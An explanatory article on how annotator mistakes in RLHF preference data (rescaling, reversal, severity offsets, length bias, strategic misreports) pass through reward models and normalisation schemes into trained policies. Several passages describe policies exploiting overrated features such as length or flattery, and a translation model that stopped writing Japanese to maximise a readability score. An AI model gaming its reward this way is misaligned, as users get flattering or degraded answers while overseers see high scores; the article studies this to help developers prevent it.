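# Which annotator errors are harmless and which corrupt learned values

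## How does an annotator's mistake reach a trained model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Most people can tell which of two replies is clearer or more tactful, for example, but few could define clarity or tact. The people who judge the answers are called annotators or raters, and another AI model can also do this job. Some of the raters' mistakes cancel out or only slow the learning, but others remain in the finished model as if they were people's real preferences.

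*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI first fine-tuned a language model on roughly 10,000 example answers so that it would reply to questions and not just continue the text. For about 33,000 prompts, raters then compared the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the last stage, the first model, now called the policy, answered about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored these answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Raters judge nothing in this stage, so a rater's mistake reaches the policy indirectly, through the scores the reward model gives to answers the rater never saw.

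Training has since gained many more stages, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but it still uses human judgements. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card*, from July 2026, lists "preference selection" among the jobs that paid workers do for the company's models. Lambert reports that academic work finds preference labels from AI models perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. They also tend to collect this data in rounds, using answers from a recent version of the model being trained, so a bias the model picks up in one round can affect the answers raters see in the next.

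### From judgements to scores

A rating is a score for a single answer, such as 4 out of 5, and a comparison is a choice between two answers to the same prompt. Developers mostly train on comparisons. In some interfaces, annotators also mark how much better the winner is, on a scale of up to eight steps, but developers usually keep only which answer won. They can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

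Annotators use rating scales very differently, which is one reason to prefer comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One annotator gave an extreme score (1 or 5) 10% of the time and another 81% of the time. When annotators compared pairs instead, their rankings matched the group's consensus modestly better, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. But annotators also differed in how they compared pairs, since some never declared a tie and others did so a quarter of the time.

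The winner of a comparison need not be correct, as Lambert points out, because both answers may be wrong and the rater may have picked the less bad one. So a false answer marked as the winner is not in itself a labelling mistake.

To turn choices into scores, developers normally assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that suits the ranking of competitors by their match results. Write x for the prompt, y1 and y2 for two answers, and r(x,y) for the score of an answer. The model then assumes that

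P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives y1 a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each label pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, with more force the less the model expected that result. Suppose y1 scores 1 point higher than another answer, so the model predicts that it will win about 73% of comparisons, and raters prefer it in 73 out of 100. Each of those 73 labels widens the gap with a force of 0.27, and each of the other 27 narrows it with a force of 0.73. These forces balance, so the gap stays where the predicted share equals the observed share. Because the labels don't record why a rater chose an answer, anything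 that changes the observed share also changes the scores.

In practice almost no pair of answers gets 100 comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public leaderboard on which 130 AI models met in 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per model. An answer in a typical preference dataset appears in only one comparison. The reward model therefore has to score answers by features that many of them share, such as length, tone or the presence of a correct calculation. Thousands of comparisons inform how it scores those features, so a slip on one pair has little effect, but if raters show the same habit whenever a certain feature is present, its effect accumulates.

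The Bradley-Terry assumption is only an approximation. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that it rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They add that real preferences contain such cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons. Lambert still considers the assumption useful and says it often works well.

### From scores to behaviour

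The policy could maximise its score by drifting into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers discourage this with a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's spread of answers has moved from where it started. The training goal becomes

average r(x,y) − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the starting policy and β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and that it preserves some variety. The best possible policy under this goal has a simple form:

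π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

At the optimum, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scored one ends up 2.7 times as likely when β is 1, and 7.4 times as likely when β is 0.5. Actual training only approaches this optimum, so these figures indicate the direction and rough size of the effect.

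Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It is designed to reach the same optimum under the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so raters' errors enter training in much the same way.

### Error against which standard?

Calling a judgement mistaken requires a standard to check it against. One possible standard is the rater's own considered judgement, meaning what the same person would say with enough time, attention and information. The other is the developer's specification, a written account of how the model should behave. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said its specification would serve as guidelines for researchers and trainers who work on RLHF. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI added that the specification helps people tell whether a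 behaviour is "a bug or a feature", and acknowledged that training sometimes teaches a model behaviour that the specification rules out.

The same label can be correct by one of the two standards and wrong by the other. One of OpenAI's published examples is a request for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer supplies the plan, and the non-compliant one begins by asking the user to justify the venture ethically. A rater who finds the tobacco trade indefensible might, after real thought, prefer the second answer. Her label would be accurate by her own judgement but an error under the specification. If she suppressed her view and followed the specification, her label would be correct under it but would misreport her judgement.

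How to fix an error depends on which standard is used to define it. A mis-click is an error by either standard, and better pay, more time or a second look can remove such lapses of attention. These measures would not change the tobacco label, because more reflection only makes the rater surer of it. Clearer instructions might change it, if she follows them. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters apply the instructions or their own values.

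Two raters who disagree about the same pair can both be right if each label is measured against the rater's own judgement, but not if both are measured against a specification. When both are right, averaging their labels erases a real difference between people. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, so the labels may not even reveal that such groups exist. A workable convention is to follow the specification wherever it covers the case and the rater's considered judgement wherever it doesn't. The intended value of an answer, u(x,y), is its value under that convention.

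### An equation for a rater's report

Sun and colleagues describe an annotator as someone who compares the true value of each answer plus a personal bias. If the differences between those biases are independent random draws from a logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reaches the formula by a neighbouring route: it gives every annotator their own set of values and adds random noise of a particular shape, the Gumbel distribution, to each one. In both derivations the random part has no lasting direction. Real raters have habits, and it helps to write the habits separately from the noise. Let rater j's report on an answer be

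s_j(x,y) = a_j·u(x,y) + b_j + c_j(x) + d_j(x,y) + noise.

The factor a_j is the rater's scale. A positive value other than 1 means rescaling, where the rater stretches or compresses all differences by the same factor. A negative value means reversal, where the rater consistently favours the worse answer, perhaps after misreading which button means "better". Reversal is an old idea in crowdsourcing research. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes an earlier model that amounts to a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models, one with the true scores and one with those scores negated.

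The rater offset b_j is how severe or lenient a rater is across everything they rate. The prompt-only shift c_j(x) depends on the question but not on the answer, as when a rater who dislikes questions about tax marks down every answer to them. The prompt-and-response bias d_j(x,y) favours some answers to a prompt over others because of something that should not count. The tobacco rater's preference for moral questions is an example if the specification is the standard, and so is a preference for long or confident answers.

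Now let the rater compare two answers to one prompt, and subtract:

s_j(x,y1) − s_j(x,y2) = a_j·[u(x,y1) − u(x,y2)] + [d_j(x,y1) − d_j(x,y2)] + difference in noise.

The offset b_j and the prompt-only shift c_j(x) cancel only if the same rater judged both answers, because they then add the same amount to both scores. If a harsh rater scored y1 and a lenient one scored y2, the difference between their offsets stays in the result.

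Even a careful rater will sometimes choose the worse of two close answers, and the Bradley-Terry model already allows for that. Random flips, such as a slip of the finger, fall outside the model because they are just as likely when the right choice is obvious.

Strategic misreports do not fit the equation. A rater who wants to push the model towards a political view, or to finish quickly and still collect the fee, picks the label for its consequences and may ignore which answer they believe is better. The pattern of misreports can also change as soon as someone starts checking for it.

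In a hypothetical example, answer y1 is short and correct, with an intended value of 2, and answer y2 is longer and contains a factual error, with an intended value of 1. Raters who made no mistakes would prefer y1 in 73% of comparisons.

| Kind of error | Place in the equation | Setting in the example | Fitted gap, y1 minus y2 | Share preferring y1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 1.0 | 73% |
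| Rescaling | a_j positive, not 1 | a_j = 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Reversal | a_j negative | a_j = −1 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Rater offset | b_j | −1.5 on both answers | 1.0 | 73% |
| Prompt-only shift | c_j(x) | +1 on both answers | 1.0 | 73% |
| Prompt-and-response bias | d_j(x,y) | +1.5 for the longer answer | −0.5 | 38% |
| Random flip | noise | 20% of labels recorded backwards | 0.57 | 64% |
| Strategic misreport | none | rater picks the label that serves a purpose | no fixed value | 0% to 100% |

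Half-strength opinions and a 20% rate of slips give nearly the same share of votes, 62% and 64%, so a developer couldn't tell from the labels for this one pair which had happened. The 38% in the row for bias is ambiguous too, because raters who correctly preferred y2 by half a point would produce the same share.

### Three tests

An annotator's error can affect the trained model if it changes the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. Constant offsets and shifts that depend only on the prompt cancel in the subtraction, as long as each rater compares whole pairs. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Other errors can change the size or the sign of the difference. Rescaling changes only the size. With β at 0.5 and two answers that start out equally likely, the half-strength raters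 in the example still leave the correct answer 2.7 times as likely as the flawed one, down from 7.4 times. The bias towards length changes the sign, making the flawed answer 2.7 times as likely as the correct one.

The second test is whether the error averages out over raters and data. Independent slips don't favor any one kind of answer, so with enough labels the better answer still scores higher, even if the gap stays too small. Personal tastes also mostly cancel if they differ from rater to rater, but a shared taste remains however many people the developer hires. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies this argument to raters' condition while they work. Raters who share working conditions and have seen the same material may lean the same way on the same kind of prompt, and a reward model will probably learn that lean as if it were a preference. The paper offers an argument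 and an audit framework but does not measure the effect on a trained model. It does cite evidence from other kinds of machine learning that a larger dataset alone does not reliably stop a bias from growing.

Finally, training can amplify an annotator's error. Reinforcement learning searches for answers with high scores, so it also finds answers whose scores are too high. Errors scattered at random over individual pairs do little to steer that search, but it can exploit an error tied to a feature the policy can produce at will, such as length or flattery. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* includes a worked example in which raters' choices shift from 50% to 53%, a change small enough to miss in any modest sample. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this shift corresponds to a score gap of 0.12. If β is 0.1 and the two answers began equally likely, the optimal policy gives the favoured answer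 more than three times as often as the other.

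## Which errors leave the learned preferences unchanged?

An error in the labels is harmless if the policy trained with it behaves like the policy trained without it. Two errors are provably harmless in this sense. A shift that depends only on the prompt does not change the optimal policy, and a uniform rescaling is equivalent to choosing a different β. Both results have limits, which developers soon reach when they add several rewards together.

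### Shifts and rescaling in a single reward

A prompt-only shift, such as raters' dislike of tax questions, turns the learned reward into r(x,y) + f(x), where f can be any function of the prompt. Because f(x) cancels in any comparison of two answers to one prompt, no number of comparisons can show whether the shift exists. The trained policy hides it too. Written out in full, the optimal policy is

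π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) adds up the numerator over all possible answers, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The shift multiplies the numerator by exp(f(x)/β). It multiplies every term of Z(x) by the same factor, and the two cancel. Rafailov and colleagues build DPO on this result. Since all rewards that differ by a function of the prompt lead to the same policy, they can work with the one for which Z(x) equals 1, and they never have to compute a sum over every possible answer. They also point out a practical cost of shifts in ordinary reinforcement learning, which approaches the optimum in noisy steps. Without a baseline to subtract from the scores, the steps can become so noisy that training is unstable.

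Now multiply the reward by a positive number k. The training goal becomes

average k·r(x,y) − β · KL = k · [average r(x,y) − (β/k) · KL].

The k outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the reward by k has the same effect as dividing β by k. If two answers start out equally likely, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, the better answer ends up with a probability of 73%. Doubling the reward raises this to 88%, and so does halving β instead. Researchers often try several values of β and keep the one that works best, which would compensate for a uniform scaling of the reward without anyone noticing.

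Rescaling the reward changes the comparison probabilities, since a gap of 2 produces more lopsided votes than a gap of 1. But votes can be more lopsided either because the raters see a bigger difference between the answers or because they are more consistent, so a fitted reward measures value in units of the raters' noise.

### What the data can and cannot identify

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) extends this analysis to tasks with many steps. For each kind of data, it identifies the rewards that a learner could not tell apart even with unlimited data. This ambiguity is harmless if all of those rewards lead to the same result in the intended use.

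One source of ambiguity is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount rate, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent gains a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving. Over a complete run, these terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so the total discounted reward shifts by the same amount for all runs from the same start. If the starting state is a prompt, the shift depends only on the prompt, even though it is spread over many steps.

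Another harmless error is shifting reward between chance outcomes. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, raising the reward for one by 1 and lowering the reward for the other by 1 leaves the action's average reward unchanged.

| Data, in unlimited supply | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of complete runs, with logistic noise | Potential shaping |
| Comparisons of complete runs, without any noise | Potential shaping, positive scaling and possibly more |
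| Choices between gambles over complete runs | Potential shaping and positive scaling |
| Actions of a noisily rational person | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Actions of a perfectly rational person | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

(All five also leave open the reward for some or all of the moves that never occur.)

Raters who make mistakes can reveal more about how much better one answer is than raters who never do. A perfect rater always picks the better answer, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 10. A rater with logistic noise picks it 52% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so the size of the gap can be inferred from the error rate. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times. In ordinary preference datasets, most answers appear in only one comparison,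 so the sizes of the learned gaps depend more on the Bradley-Terry assumption than the order of the answers does.

Whether an error is harmless also depends on where a developer uses the reward. Redistribution makes no difference as long as the odds of the outcomes stay fixed. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the odds change between training and deployment, a reward that was equivalent in training can be arbitrarily wrong wherever the odds changed.

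### When stretching does matter

Developers often train on a sum of several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. Scaling up the whole sum is still equivalent to lowering β, but scaling up one part changes the relative weight of the two. Suppose answer A scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while answer B scores 1 and 1.5. B ranks higher, by 2.5 to 2. If the helpfulness scores double, A ranks higher, by 4 to 3.5, and no value of β can reverse that. This can happen even if no judgement is biased. If hurried raters label the safety data and careful raters label the helpfulness data, the noisier safety labels will make the gaps between safety scores smaller.

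*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar imbalance that ruined a translation model. The researchers trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score. Readability varied more from answer to answer, so it dominated the training. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability. An AI judge preferred this model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time, but the figure rose to 69% after training with both scores scaled to equal spread. Software produced these scores, not raters, but the arithmetic is the same. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes the same risk for medical models, where the total mixes yes-or-no checklist items with open-ended scores from a reward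 model, and the larger numbers can mask smaller but critical ones. Its remedy is to measure the spread of each reward once, before training, and use that fixed scale throughout.

A single reward can also cause problems if its scale differs by topic. Suppose raters' judgements make the reward gap between two answers twice its true size for programming questions and half its true size for medical ones. If the true gap is 1, β = 1 and both answers start out equally likely, the better answer should reach a probability of 73% in both topics. Instead, it reaches 88% in programming and 62% in medicine. Halving β corrects medicine but raises programming to 98%. No single β gives the right probabilities in both topics, even though the answers are ranked correctly in each.

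On the weaker topic, the trained policy can even end up giving the wrong answer more often than the right one. Suppose the starting policy gives the worse of two medical answers 80% of the time. With β = 0.5, a gap of 1 would raise the better answer to 65%, but a gap of 0.5 raises it only to 40%.

A distortion that keeps outcomes in the correct order can still change which gambles an AI agent prefers, because training maximises average value. Suppose the agent can choose either a certain outcome worth 2 or a gamble with equal chances of 3 and 0. The gamble averages 1.5, so the certain outcome is better. Squaring the values keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the certain outcome is now worth 4 and the gamble averages 4.5, so the agent prefers the gamble. The only distortions that preserve all preferences between gambles are adding the same constant to every value, multiplying every value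 by the same positive number, or doing both.

Changing the relative sizes of the gaps between scores matters even when no chance is involved, because the KL penalty turns those gaps into probability ratios. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider two answers that beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. A reader would hardly notice the difference, but with β = 1, training on the raw Bradley-Terry scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten. Wang and colleagues propose replacing the score r with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of the reference answer. This keeps the order of the answers but reduces the factor of ten to 1.01.

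The same transformation changes how rewards add up. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on that sum would not favour the balanced answer. The transformed scores favour it by a factor of 1.8. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a separate AI evaluator rated the results from the transformed sum better than those from the raw sum at every strength of KL penalty that Wang and colleagues tried.

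A non-linear transformation also makes prompt-only shifts matter again. If two answers score 1 and 0, the logarithms of σ(1) and σ(0) differ by 0.38. Adding 5 to both scores reduces the difference to 0.004. Comparisons don't determine that shift, so a developer who transforms raw scores would train strongly on some prompts and hardly at all on others because of an arbitrary shift. Subtracting the reference answer's score first avoids this, because the shift affects both scores equally.

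### What normalising within a group removes

Many developers now rescale rewards automatically. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, samples a group of answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of answer i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

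Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely. The subtraction removes any shift that depends only on the prompt, and the division removes any positive scale factor shared by all answers to that prompt, so the imbalance between programming and medicine would disappear.

But the division also removes information about how much a difference matters. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that in a group of two, the better answer always gets +1 and the worse one −1, so a reward gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 10. They also show that GRPO settles on a different policy from the one given by standard RLHF's exponential formula. Subtracting the mean without dividing makes the reward part of the training goal match RLHF's again, although GRPO's penalty term still differs.

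Dividing by the standard deviation also gives prompts unequal weight, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls a "question-level difficulty bias". For answers graded only as right or wrong, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the exact weight as 1/√(p(1−p)), where p is the share of right answers. The weight is 2 when half the answers are right and about 10 when 1% or 99% are. *Plan-R1* (2025), a study of planning for self-driving vehicles, warns that the division can distort training when the designers chose the reward scales to express priorities.

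Normalising the total reward cannot restore the balance between its parts. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give an example with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. GRPO treats total scores of 0 and 1 the same as totals of 0 and 2, although the better answer meets one goal in the first case and both in the second. Like Ichihara and colleagues, they normalise each reward separately before adding them up. Stretching one reward then has no effect, which solves the problem of the hurried safety raters. But separate normalisation also removes any priority the developer built into the scales, so the developer has to restore it with explicit weights. Liu and colleagues found that weights don't always work, since a model may concentrate on whichever goal is easiest. Withholding the easier reward until the model met the harder goal worked better. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?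 (2026)*, which trains AI models for caregiving, notes that an answer that violates a safety rule can still get a positive total if its other scores are high enough.

No form of normalisation removes a bias for one answer over another. In the previous section's example of length bias, normalising the two scores still gives the longer, flawed answer +1 and the correct answer −1.

### How wrong can the model of the rater be?

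Real raters deviate from the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. Most theory on such mismatches concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers the reward that would explain a person's actions, rather than learning from comparisons. The results apply to RLHF mainly by analogy, because comparing two finished answers doesn't require the planning that acting does.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that for any dataset of continuous actions, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the learner's model, but whose reward the learner infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. Their construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset, so they consider it unlikely in practice.

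Their more hopeful result needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for one option rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improved. Under this assumption,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person,

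where the error in the model is the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed behaviour. The constant c measures how sharply the data distinguish one reward from another, and a small c makes the guarantee weak. A comparison shows why this matters. If the share of votes for an answer moves from 50% to 51%, the fitted gap changes by 0.04. If it moves from 99% to 98%, the gap changes by 0.7. The same small misfit does far more damage when the vote is nearly unanimous.

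Hong and colleagues tested their bound in simple grid worlds and in a spacecraft-landing game, where they included data from ten human players who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the model of the players became more accurate, the error in the learned reward fell steadily. These tests were small, though, because each reward had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad.

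Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They object to measuring error by the plain distance between two rewards. A reward and the same reward times 1,000 are far apart but rank all policies identically, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank them in opposite orders. They instead use a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies alike. By that measure, they show that for the standard models of noisily rational people, a mismatch is tolerable if and only if the person behaves as the model would predict for someone with slightly different values. They also prove that no continuous model of behaviour guarantees a small error for every small deviation. One reason is that a tiny deviation can reverse the order of two answers in a comparison,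 since score gaps of +0.01 and −0.01 produce vote shares of 50.25% and 49.75%. Such a reversal does little harm in itself, because the two answers are almost equally good.

The learner can misjudge a person's rationality temperature (how reliably their choices follow their values) by any factor and still rank all policies correctly, because the error only rescales the inferred reward. Similarly, in RLHF, if raters are twice as consistent as the developer assumed, every gap between learned rewards doubles, and doubling β undoes the effect. This works only if consistency is the same for every rater and every topic.

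A wrong discount rate is much more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the assumed rate rules out any useful guarantee, as does a tiny error in the assumptions about how actions lead to outcomes. The discount rate matters because potential shaping terms cancel only when the learner uses the person's own rate, so a very large term can have no effect at one rate and dominate at another. Hong and colleagues nevertheless derive bounds that grow only in proportion to the error in these same two assumptions. The results are compatible because Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward, whereas a reward with one unknown number cannot contain a huge hidden shaping term. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results. Neural reward models are flexible, so the reassuring experiments are weak evidence about them.

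The learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

Freedman and colleagues simulated robots in grid worlds that misjudged which options a person could choose from, and measured the reward the robots lost as a result. When the best option was available to the person, the average loss was close to zero. Robots that assumed too few options lost 0.04 and robots that assumed too many gained 0.04, a symmetry that the researchers also prove under certain conditions. When the best option was not available to the person, the average loss was 0.23 if the robot's list included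 all of the person's real options and 2.06 if it left some out. In the latter case, the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list, and the robot then learns the opposite of what the person wants. Most individual errors still did no damage. The median loss was zero in every category, and a few very large losses drove up the average.

This mistake should be rarer in a comparison, because the options are on the screen, but it can still happen when a rater skims. If the correct calculation is at the end of a long answer and the rater stops halfway, they have judged a different answer from the one the reward model will score.

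## Do harsh and lenient raters distort what is learned?

A rater's severity cancels out when the same person judges both answers, but when a different person scores each one, differences in severity can make the worse answer score higher.

### When an offset survives

Suppose system P's answers deserve 5.0 on a seven-point scale and system Q's deserve 4.5. A rater who is one point harsh gives P 4.0, and a different rater who is one point lenient gives Q 5.5. Q now appears 1.5 points better, although it is half a point worse. Either rater alone would have ranked the systems correctly, since the harsh one would have given P and Q 4.0 and 3.5, and the lenient one 6.0 and 5.5. Developers who turn ratings into comparisons should therefore compare only scores from the same rater.

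Averaging over more raters helps, but slowly. Suppose raters' offsets have a standard deviation of one point, and four raters score P while four others score Q. The difference between the two groups' average offsets then has a standard deviation of 0.71, which is more than the true gap between the systems. Reducing this to 0.25 takes 32 raters per system. Having the same raters score more answers doesn't help, because each rater has the same offset on every answer.

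This calculation also assumes that the developer assigns raters at random. If the harsher raters mostly receive long answers, a reward model trained on the scores will learn that long answers are worse. If a more lenient team scores a new model's answers, that model will look like an improvement.

Offsets also affect thumbs-up data, where a user approves or rejects a single answer. Suppose both raters approve anything they would score at 5 or above. The harsh rater rejects P and the lenient one approves Q, so the order is wrong again. Giving both answers to one rater doesn't recover the right order, because the harsh rater would reject both and the lenient one would approve both. Any fixed cut-off has this problem, including a rule that keeps only answers scoring 5 or more for the next round of training.

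In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how much damage a cut-off can do by comparing human grades with those of twelve AI models on 977 Brazilian practice exam essays, scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model scored 30 points above the human graders and the harshest 189 points below. Yet every model's scores correlated about equally with the human scores, between .47 and .56. Correlation isn't affected by constant offsets, so a developer who chose a judge by its correlation with humans would learn nothing about its severity.

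With a pass mark of 600, one of the harsher models wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Sunkavalli then estimated the model's average offset from human scores on 100 essays and subtracted it from the model's scores. Wrong fails dropped to 10%, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%, so the model still misjudged about a quarter of the essays. Subtracting the offset corrected the model's general severity but not its disagreements with humans about particular essays.

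An AI judge's severity can also change when a new version replaces the old one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched judges between two rounds of training could mistake the lower scores for a fall in quality. Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays with both versions reliably detected four of five such shifts, though the smallest, of 19 points, required about 100 essays.

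### Estimating severity

Examination boards have long faced the same problem, because different examiners mark different scripts. One of their standard tools is the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the examiners together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to ratings of AI output. In simplified notation, the model is

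log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ.

P_k is the probability that a rater gives an answer the score k, so the left side is the log-odds of giving k and not the score one step below it. The four terms on the right are

- θ, the quality of the answer;
- δ, the difficulty of the criterion, since raters may give high marks for clarity more readily than for completeness;
- ρ, the severity of the rater;
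- τ, the threshold for this step on the scale, since moving from 6 to 7 may take more than moving from 3 to 4.

Suppose a rater of average severity (ρ = 0) is equally likely to give an answer a 4 or a 5. A rater with ρ = 1, choosing between the same two scores, gives the 5 27% of the time.

The model can separate a rater's harshness from an answer's quality only if the raters score some of the same answers. P's 4.0 might come from a harsh rater scoring a good answer or a fair rater scoring a mediocre one, and the scores of P and Q alone are consistent with both. Suppose both raters also score a third answer, and the harsh one gives it 3.0 while the lenient one gives it 5.0. The lenient rater appears to be 2 points more generous. Subtracting 2 from Q's 5.5 leaves 3.5, which correctly puts P ahead by half a point.

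Real ratings are noisy, so one shared answer is not enough. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per answer. Two raters can be compared without sharing answers if a third rater shares answers with each of them. But if one group of raters works on answers that nobody else rates, we cannot tell from the data whether its low ratings reflect harsh raters or poor answers.

Raters differ in how much of the scale they use. A rater with central tendency keeps to the middle, while a rater with extremity favours the ends. Imagine a central rater who halves every answer's distance from the midpoint of 4. An answer worth 6.4 gets 5.2, so it loses to an answer worth 5.6 that an accurate rater scored correctly. Adding a constant to the central rater's scores can't fix this, because they are too low for good answers and too high for bad ones. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore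 give each rater their own set of thresholds. Widely spaced thresholds indicate central tendency, since such a rater gives the highest and lowest scores only to exceptionally good or bad answers.

### Does correcting for severity change the ranking?

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested the method on ratings OpenAI had collected for its early research on summarising text. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, giving 6,312 ratings. The summaries came from 19 "policies", which here include human writers and the rule of copying an article's first three sentences.

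The raters agreed only moderately. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements more, ranged from .31 for coherence to .50 for accuracy. Raw agreement looks better (two raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time) because most scores were high and chance alone would produce many matches. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, one of whom also kept to the middle of the scale.

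In the raw averages, the top two AI systems were trained only on example summaries, and the best system trained with human feedback came third. After the correction, two systems trained with human feedback ranked above all the other systems and the human-written summaries. Severe raters, including the one with central tendency, had scored the system that benefited most.

There are several reasons to treat the new ranking with caution. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report that most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so consistent harshness or leniency should largely have cancelled out in the raw averages too. A simpler model with no rater terms had already moved one of the two winners from third place to second, so not all of the change came from correcting for raters. They also fitted a separate model to each policy because the data could not support a single model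 with a term for policy. Scales fitted separately may not share a zero point. They had no independent measure of quality to check the result against. They call the work "a proof-of-concept rather than a definitive measurement analysis" and recommend a larger study.

### Ranking answers and grading them

Generalizability theory, another method from educational testing, separates the errors that affect a ranking from those that affect only the level of the scores. It divides the variation in scores into parts. In the simplest case, σ²(person) is the real variation between the people being assessed, σ²(rater) is the variation in raters' severity, and σ²(person×rater, residual) is everything else, including one rater's particular liking for one person's work. For an AI developer, the "persons" are answers or systems. If n raters each score everyone, the error in the average score is

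- for relative decisions, such as which of two answers is better: σ²(person×rater, residual) / n;
- for absolute decisions, such as whether an answer passes: [σ²(rater) + σ²(person×rater, residual)] / n.

The first formula omits severity because it shifts everyone's score equally. *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement* (Rast and Clayson, 2026) explains this for the similar case of easy and hard tasks. Reliability is σ²(person) divided by the sum of σ²(person) and the error, so perfect reliability is 1. If each system has its own raters, as P and Q did, σ²(rater) counts as error in relative decisions as well.

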